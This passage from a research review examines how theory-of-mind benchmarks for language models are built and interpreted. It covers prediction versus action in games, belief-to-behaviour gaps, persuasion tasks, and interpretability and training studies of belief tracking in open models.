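This could just mean that the method is too weak to detect real groups. To check, the researchers simulated 100 sets of scores with groups about as distinct as those in a sample of 345 people who took five of the tests. The correct grouping passed the 5% standard in 97 sets, so the comparison with random groupings would probably have detected groups this distinct. However, those five tests measure working memory and cognitive control, and nobody knows whether mindreading tests form an equally distinct group in people.

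One reason for the result may be that some tests no longer measure what they were designed to measure when they are turned into text. In a memory test, a person has to hold a list of digits in mind, but a model doesn't because the list stays in its prompt. Tests of the same ability in people may therefore not make the same demands on a model. Digit span (repeating a list of digits) and the n-back task (spotting a letter that also came up two or three steps earlier) both test working memory, and they correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. The models' scores were very reliable, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation. Digit span and the Stroop task (naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word) correlated at only 0.06 in people but at 0.44 in models.

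The mindreading tests kept their original wording, so this explanation fits them less well. But only two of the 13 tests measure mindreading, and the analysis pools all five groups. It doesn't support the idea that models have a separate mindreading ability, and is only weak evidence against it. A better study would include several mindreading tests in different formats, along with stories of the same length and difficulty that don't involve minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) takes a step in this direction by comparing how well models' mindreading scores and ordinary language scores predict their understanding of what speakers mean, taking model size into account in both cases.

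### Predicting a partner's move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind, which they define as the ability to predict what others will do. They contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. They argue that we take for granted that people who can predict a partner's behaviour will use the prediction, but that we can't assume this of a language model, because its answer to one question may be unconnected to its answer to the next.

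Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. The table shows the points a model earns in each round.

| Model plays | Partner plays rock | Partner plays paper | Partner plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The partner plays the same move for 100 rounds. If it always plays rock, the model should soon notice and play paper from then on. Literal theory of mind is the percentage of the partner's moves that the model predicts correctly when asked. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the number of points the model loses by not playing the best possible response:

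regret per round = (points from the best response − points earned) / number of rounds

The best response earns one point per round. A model that plays the three moves equally often earns nothing on average, so its regret is 1. The researchers also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
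|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B Chat won about 14 more rounds than it lost. If it had acted on its predictions, the difference would have been about 88. Llama 2 70B and Falcon did no better than a player who ignores the partner. The standard advice for rock, paper, scissors is to mix the three moves evenly, because no opponent can exploit that. The models may have picked up this advice from their training data. Against a partner who always plays rock, an even mix wins only about a third of the rounds, while always playing paper would win all of them.

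The gap is very large, but neither measure is much evidence of mindreading. After 50 rounds of rock, predicting another rock only requires continuing a pattern, which is what a language model's training prepares it for. Responding well doesn't require thinking about the partner's mind either. The best player in the table is a program that counts the partner's past moves and learns which of its own moves work best. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define theory of mind by what an agent can do, not how it does it. But a task that a counting program can master is not a test of mindreading by Quesque and Rossetti's mentalizing criterion. The experiment shows that these models failed to use a prediction they could make.

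People don't always apply what they know about others either, as adults' mistakes in the Director task show, although an adult who lost to a partner playing only rock would be very unusual. The models in the table date from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. The distinction between knowing something about others and acting on it still matters when interpreting a benchmark score.

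### From a character's belief to a character's behaviour

A gap can also appear when a model only answers questions. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, distinguish recognising what someone believes (explicit theory of mind) from using that belief to predict or judge the person's behaviour (applied theory of mind). They define the gap as accuracy on explicit questions minus accuracy on applied ones.

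Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, in which each story has one explicit question and two applied questions. A story might say that the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour and that Mary carries the carton to the till. The explicit question is whether Mary knows the milk is sour. The applied questions are whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying for it would be reasonable. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which could prompt a model to consider the character's knowledge.

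Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the explicit questions correctly. It predicted behaviour correctly in 28.9% of stories and judged it correctly in 26.2%. Its overall score of 51.5% suggests a mediocre model and doesn't show how widely its results varied by question type.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Llama's applied scores are far below that, and GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged behaviour correctly only 3.1% of the time, so these models were consistently choosing the wrong answer. One likely reason is that they answered from what the reader knows. A reader who knows the milk is sour would complain, and might call it unreasonable to pay. Saxena and colleagues found such errors when they read through the models' mistakes.

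The near-perfect explicit score also needs a control, such as stories in which Mary has already smelled the milk. Without one, a model could score well just by attributing ignorance to everyone, as LLaMA2-70B probably did on the faux pas test.

Saxena and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the ability to apply beliefs or had it but didn't use it. They reminded the models of the character's mental state, put example questions with answers in the prompt, or briefly trained a small add-on to the model on those examples. The table shows Llama's results.

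| Help | Predicts behaviour correctly | Judges behaviour correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 26% |
| Answered examples in the prompt | 66% | 14% |
| Reminder and brief training | 70% | 34% |

The reminder alone raised the accuracy of Llama's behaviour predictions to 63%, while training alone raised it to 37%. This fits *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), which divides mindreading tasks into two steps: deciding whether and how to think about minds, and then making the right inference. A reminder does much of the first step for the model.

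But 63% is only 13 points better than guessing, so Llama often failed even when given the belief. The effect of the answered examples is also ambiguous, because they made Llama better at predicting behaviour but worse at judging it, which could happen if it picked up a preference for certain answers. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that answered examples can supply facts relevant to the test question, and that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge.

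The gap was also much smaller on benchmarks other than SimpleToM. Across three models, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM, but from −1 to 9 points on OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters. On DynToM, where mental states change over time, one model did 7 points better on the applied questions. So the large gap may have more to do with SimpleToM's questions than with a general split between recognising beliefs and using them. The three models are small by current standards, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether the best models have a gap.

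### Persuading someone whose wishes are unknown

In these benchmarks the model still only observes other people's interactions. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had a model and human participants play a game in which they tried to change someone else's mind. The persuader chats with a target, who has to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The two also value the effects differently.

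The researchers designed each game so that the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others. The invented scores below follow the same rules and show how much the target likes each proposal given what the target knows. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| What the target knows | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial facts | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
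| Also an advantage of A and a drawback of C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target stays with C if the persuader says nothing and moves to B if the persuader says everything. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts the target is missing and how the target will react to them. A fact helps only if the target cares about it. If the target distrusts rapid development, telling them that A speeds it up will backfire.

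In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the other, the persuader had to ask or infer this from the conversation. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it couldn't. People did moderately well in both conditions. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind, their term for drawing on an understanding of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour when planning how to influence someone.

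In two further experiments, the targets were people who either acted out assigned values or followed their own. Both times, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders. Its advantage was statistically significant when it had information about the target's mental states. The researchers infer that o3 can persuade people without understanding them, for instance through rhetoric.

That inference is plausible, but human targets, unlike the program, often say what they care about without being asked, so o3 may have learned their values from those remarks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether o3's arguments changed with what the target had said. Success at persuasion is poor evidence of mindreading either way, because a good speech can win over listeners the speaker knows nothing about.

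Models did better in a more recent study. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give another character a particular belief by moving objects and directing people, without talking the character into it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its performance was less robust when the context changed. So at least one model can plan actions around what someone else will come to believe. This doesn't contradict the result for o3, since GPT-5 is a newer model and the task is different.

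### Whether failure in action shows poor mindreading

Interactive tasks require more than answering one question about a story. A persuader has to remember what the target has said, plan several messages ahead and notice when there is enough information to act. Hu and colleagues warn that added complexity can turn a test of theory of mind into a test of general reasoning. A model may fail such a task because it plans badly, even if it understands minds well.

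The objection is weak against the rock-paper-scissors result, because the prompt contains the whole history of the game and the best reply follows from the prediction in one step. But the game avoids these extra demands only because it is so simple that it doesn't require mindreading.

Memory is a more serious concern when beliefs change over time, and *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) treats tracking these changes as a memory problem. Saxena and colleagues' DynToM results allow a rough check of this view, because some of their prompts included tables of the characters' mental states, so models didn't have to infer or remember them. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with a similar prompt without the tables: 42% versus 38% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 22% versus 21% for Llama, and 14.5% versus 14.3% for GPT-oss. Guessing among the seven or eight answer choices would give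 about 13%.

These models' main difficulty must therefore have been relating the characters' mental states to each other or handling the questions. It wasn't remembering what the characters believed, and it can't have been working that out, because the models were given this information. Relating mental states could count as part of mindreading, since understanding people includes understanding how a disappointed hope leads to anger. Trouble with the questions would not be a failure of mindreading, and GPT-oss's results are so close to guessing that it may not have coped with the format at all. A low score on DynToM is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell what people believe.

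Moore and colleagues' study includes a partial control, because both conditions use the same rules and require the persuader to choose which facts to reveal. Since o3 did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, its failure when it couldn't see them can't be because it misunderstood the game or couldn't reason from someone's desires to their choice. It must have had trouble recognising that it needed to ask questions, asking the right ones, or using the answers.

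Whether that counts as poor mindreading depends partly on the definition. Someone who chooses excellent presents from a wish list but never wonders what a friend without a list would like lacks a social skill, even if all their inferences about other people are correct. But a model might be just as bad at asking for missing information when no other mind is involved.

Researchers could test this by replacing the target with a machine that has hidden settings. The model would query the settings and then choose which two switches to flip, with the same number of steps and the same payoffs as with the target. The condition without a director serves the same purpose in the Director task. If o3 also failed with the machine, its problem would be with gathering information in general. Failing only with the target would be much better evidence that it has difficulty reasoning about minds.

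## How models arrive at their answers

Ullman draws a dilemma from Kosinski's early work on language models. If a model passes every false-belief test that psychologists give to children, either the tests are valid and the model has theory of mind, or the model lacks theory of mind and psychologists need to re-examine the tests and perhaps abandon them. Kosinski chose the first option.

### Matching answers or matching computations

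Hu and colleagues reject the dilemma by comparing it with the mirror test of self-recognition. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. A child or animal that touches its own forehead instead of the reflection seems to recognise itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

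A psychologist can reasonably believe that children pass the Sally story by thinking about Sally and still doubt that a model does. As Ullman points out, children receive far less language than a model and are probably built differently. The dilemma arises only if a test must be valid for everyone or for no one.

The robot shows that passing a test doesn't prove a system has the ability being tested, but not that language models work the way the robot does. The robot would touch its forehead whenever it saw a red button, so a few more trials would reveal the simple rule it follows. GPT-4 passed many of Kosinski's matched control stories, so it can't be relying on a rule that simple.

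Hu and colleagues distinguish three things that people may mean when they credit a model with theory of mind:

1. The model gives the same answers as people.
2. It also reaches them by the same computation.
3. That computation is a theory of how mental states cause behaviour, which the model runs in reverse to infer mental states from actions.

They argue that researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly rely on the models' answers matching people's, while those who deny it use altered test items to show that the computation differs. Both sides can be right, but it is hard to establish that a model's computation matches people's, partly because psychologists don't agree on what people do. People may use a theory, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or link visible behaviour directly to mental states.

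Hu and colleagues want tests that target the computation behind a model's answers, and give BigToM as an example. But Soubki and Rambow's results suggest that even BigToM contains simpler patterns that a model could use to answer.

### The case for judging by behaviour

*Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) draws on Alan Turing's argument that we can't observe thinking in other people any more than in machines. We follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and could extend it to machines that behave as we do.

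A well-known objection is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages perfectly by following instructions, without understanding any of them. Kosinski agrees that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but compares them to a single neuron, which doesn't understand anything either. He argues that if every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain were replaced with a tiny room whose operator did exactly what the neuron had done, the brain would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind.

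The replica argument gives good reason to think a machine could have theory of mind, but little reason to judge by behaviour alone. The replica copies the brain's computation neuron by neuron, whereas a language model could produce the same answers in a very different way. Kosinski leaves readers to decide whether current models have theory of mind.

There is also a practical case for focusing on behaviour. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, gave models and adults true-or-false questions with up to six layers of mental states. On the hardest questions, GPT-4 got 93% right and the adults 82%. The researchers argue that such results matter however the model produces them, because a model that can infer people's goals could help or manipulate those people. They add that a non-human process shouldn't count against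 a model if it is general and robust, but relying on statistical shortcuts might.

Knowing how a model reaches its answers helps developers predict where it will fail. They might not need to know this if they could test a product in every situation it will face, but in practice they can't.

### Testing for one consistent theory

Researchers can learn something about how a model reaches its answers from the answers alone if they choose the questions carefully. Pang and colleagues recommend tasks whose pattern differs radically from that of published ones. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) built two such tasks to test whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applies a single theory of how mental states cause behaviour, even if it differs from the human one.

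In the first task, ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He either likes both fruits or dislikes one. The researchers described all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and likes to GPT-4o, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

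Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket does. This is true for four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers matched a rule-based model of human reasoning more closely than they matched that strategy or versions of the rule-based model that ignored beliefs or desires.

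The second task, MovieWorld, replaces the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in five minutes and the other in 90. The genres action and romance replace the fruits. GPT-4o again agreed best with the model of human reasoning, though less closely than in the first task. The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its matching answers in the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
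|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41–0.56 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 | 0.09–0.27 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 | 0.20–0.57 |

The two worlds aren't quite logically equivalent, although Muchovej and colleagues consider them so and therefore expected correlations close to 1. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but he can't watch only the action in an action romance. If he dislikes romance, he might sensibly wait for a pure action film. This difference changes the best answer in two of the 27 combinations, which lowers the correlation for a perfectly consistent reasoner to about 0.78. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is still well below that.

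The low correlation for likes is harder to interpret. Jason should open the nearby box in 23 of the 27 combinations, so seeing him do so usually reveals little about his tastes. GPT-4o often had to guess, so different guesses for fruit and films don't necessarily show that it had two theories of mind.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's predictions fitted its explanations. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes oranges, it should also predict that walk when told he dislikes oranges. For a stricter version of the check, they used Bayes' rule:

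probability of a mental state, given the action ∝ probability of the action, given the mental state × prior probability of the mental state

GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect consistency on both versions, in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but imperfect consistency doesn't show that they are. They also compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people, who may be inconsistent too. The results are good evidence that GPT-4o didn't apply a single consistent theory throughout, but weaker evidence that it had no theory of mind.

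### Tracing an answer inside a model

Kosinski tried to trace how GPT-4 reached its answers by revealing a story to it one sentence at a time. After John put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 gave a probability of about 100% that he would look there. That probability stayed the same after Mark moved the cat to the box, but GPT-4's prediction of the cat's actual location changed. GPT-4 therefore distinguished where John would look from where the cat was. However, a model that always predicted that people look where they last put things would produce the same pattern.

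To find out how a model gets from the story to the answer, researchers have to examine its internal parts. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. It has 48 layers, each with 40 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers used causal mediation analysis, which changes a component's output to test whether that component affects the answer.

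One of their stories is about Alice, who sees a food truck and plans to come back to it. The method works as follows:

1. **Write two versions of the story.** In the first, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has left. In the second, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. In both, she will look on Elm Avenue.
2. **Record one head.** Run the model on the first version and save that head's output at the last word of the prompt.
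3. **Transplant its output.** Run the model on the second version, but replace the same head's output with the saved one.
4. **Measure the change.** See how far the model's preference shifts from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane.
5. **Repeat.** Do this for all 1,920 heads and many pairs of stories.

The right answer is the same in both versions, so a head that only carries the answer "Elm Avenue" should have no effect. A head that signals that Alice's belief is out of date should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second version, Juniper Lane. The researchers score each head like this:

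effect = (score for Juniper Lane − score for Elm Avenue) after the transplant − the same difference before it

If Elm Avenue was five points ahead before the transplant and two points ahead afterwards, the head's effect is three.

The attention heads that signaled an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, the sum of the two sets of effects closely predicted the combined effects, with a correlation of 0.98. Sahin and colleagues found the same two-stage pattern in a second open model, Gemma-2-27B.

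They then looked for the first group of heads in tasks without beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the truck is in the picture. In another, a Python program either copies a list or gives the same list a second name, then changes the original. A copy keeps the old value, while a second name refers to the changed list. In both tasks, as in the belief task, the model has to determine whether something still reflects an earlier state.

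Mostly the same heads mattered in each task, and the correlations between tasks were 0.76 to 0.87. The researchers also calculated how these heads' output typically changed when something was out of date, then added that change to the heads' output while the model did a different task. The table shows how strongly this pushed the model towards the other answer, compared with adding the change calculated from that same task.

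| Where the change came from | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal from Python code noticeably changed Qwen2.5-14B's answer about Alice, so the model doesn't answer these belief questions only by recalling stories like Sally's. But the signals aren't fully interchangeable, since the one from code had less than a quarter of the usual effect on photograph stories.

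The method also leaves out an important part of the process, because the researchers transplanted outputs only at the last word. By then, the model may already have inferred that Alice missed the move. That inference depends on knowing that people who don't see something usually don't know about it, which the Python task doesn't require. The model could therefore use mindreading knowledge early on and general processes later. Sahin and colleagues accept that there may be belief-specific processes they didn't find.

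### False photographs in people and models

Psychologists have long used photographs as a control for false-belief tasks. Deborah Zaitchik published a version for preschoolers in 1990. In these photograph tasks, someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child says where it is in the picture. The child has to set aside the object's real location, as with Sally's marble, but doesn't have to think about anyone's mind.

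A photograph is an imperfect match for Alice's belief, because it accurately shows where the truck was, while she is wrong about where it is now. A signpost turned the wrong way is a closer match, because it misrepresents the present.

Researchers have also used these controls in brain imaging. Sahin and colleagues report that the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have specialised machinery for mindreading, but Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta asked in a 2011 paper whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory.

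These studies don't establish that people have mechanisms specific to beliefs and models lack them, because they used the photograph control in opposite ways. The brain researchers looked for activity that remains after subtracting the response to photographs. Subtraction removes whatever the two tasks share, so people may still rely on shared mechanisms. Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks share, which leaves open whether models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. The methods also support different kinds of conclusion, because a brain region can be active without being necessary for the answer, while transplanting a head's output tests whether it affects the answer.

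### Whether general machinery counts against theory of mind

People use memory, language and self-control to understand each other, and all three have other uses. If relying on such general abilities ruled out theory of mind, people might not have it either. The finding about Qwen2.5-14B is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model lacks theory of mind. It would be stronger evidence if the model handled people and photographs in exactly the same way.

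A system could pass the Sally story by assuming that Sally believes whatever she last saw. This assumption would fail when beliefs depend on more than what people see, such as when someone works something out from a friend's mood or doubts a known liar. The six open models that Nickel and colleagues tested did badly on both kinds of story when answering directly, but nobody has shown that this assumption was the reason.

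A system that understands people also has to keep track of who believes what. Sahin and colleagues suggest stories with at least three locations, or with two characters who have different information. When the story has only Alice and two streets, a model can answer correctly using a general signal that means "use the old location". If Bob has seen the truck somewhere else, the model has to connect each location to the right person.

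### Following a model through training

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) suggests that this connection can go wrong. The study used two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, whose developers released versions saved throughout training, so the researchers could see which abilities appeared first.

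The researchers used 192 short stories. In one, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he watches. The story ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. They also tested situation modelling, the ability to keep track of a story's facts, such as where the wine was at the start and who moved it.

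Size alone didn't improve performance. The Pythia models stayed around chance overall even at 12 billion parameters, while the two larger Olmo2 models improved late in their initial training, after training on more than ten times as much text as Pythia. That is far more language than any person encounters in a lifetime.

The largest Olmo2 model, with 13 billion parameters, came closest to mindreading, but the wording of the question strongly affected its answers. The table shows how often it chose the wine's old location, averaged over its initial training. A perfect mindreader would choose that location 100% of the time in the first column and 0% in the second.

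| End of the story | David missed the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 68% | 50% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 30% | 22% |

What David had seen changed these figures by 8 to 18 percentage points, while the word "thinks" changed them by 28 to 38. This may be because "thinks" often hints in ordinary writing that someone is mistaken. The averages include early versions of the model, so they understate its final ability. But even late in this training, when the model's accuracy rose on false beliefs described without "thinks", its accuracy fell on true beliefs described with the word. The model was probably becoming more likely to choose the old location in general. Later training to follow instructions improved its answers about false beliefs described without "thinks", but didn't remove the effect of the word.

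Situation modelling mostly improved earlier than false-belief performance and reached a higher level. We would expect this order if a model uses the facts of a story to work out what the characters believe. But facts the story states outright are also easier to report, so a model could learn to report them first without using them to work out beliefs.

Other results fit less well with the idea that the model built a coherent picture. It could usually say that Marta had moved the wine, yet when asked where Marta thought it was, it favoured the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, as though it had attributed his false belief to her. It also tended to name Marta when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, and rewording the question didn't help. A model that doesn't know David put the wine there can't properly work out why he would look there.

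### What a few open models can show

Outside researchers need access to a model's internal parts to transplant outputs, and to its saved versions to compare stages of training. The companies behind the most capable models rarely give them this access. The largest model in the two studies of this kind has 27 billion parameters, and much stronger models may solve the same stories differently. The Olmo2 results show how a modest and unreliable ability develops, and a strong one may develop differently.

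Sahin and colleagues also used simple stories, with three basic plots that each had one change and no beliefs about beliefs. They cite research in which GPT-4o got only 9% of questions right, and Llama-3.1-70B none, on more varied stories that a program had selected to be difficult. The selection partly explains these low scores, but they show that a mechanism that works for the food truck story may not be enough for others. Researchers could test this by transplanting the same heads' outputs in longer stories, where characters come and go, talk to each other and change their minds.

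Muchovej and colleagues' consistency test requires only a model's answers and their probabilities, which researchers can estimate by asking the same question many times. Researchers could therefore repeat the test on newer closed models. They could also give people the same questions to find out how consistent human mindreading is.
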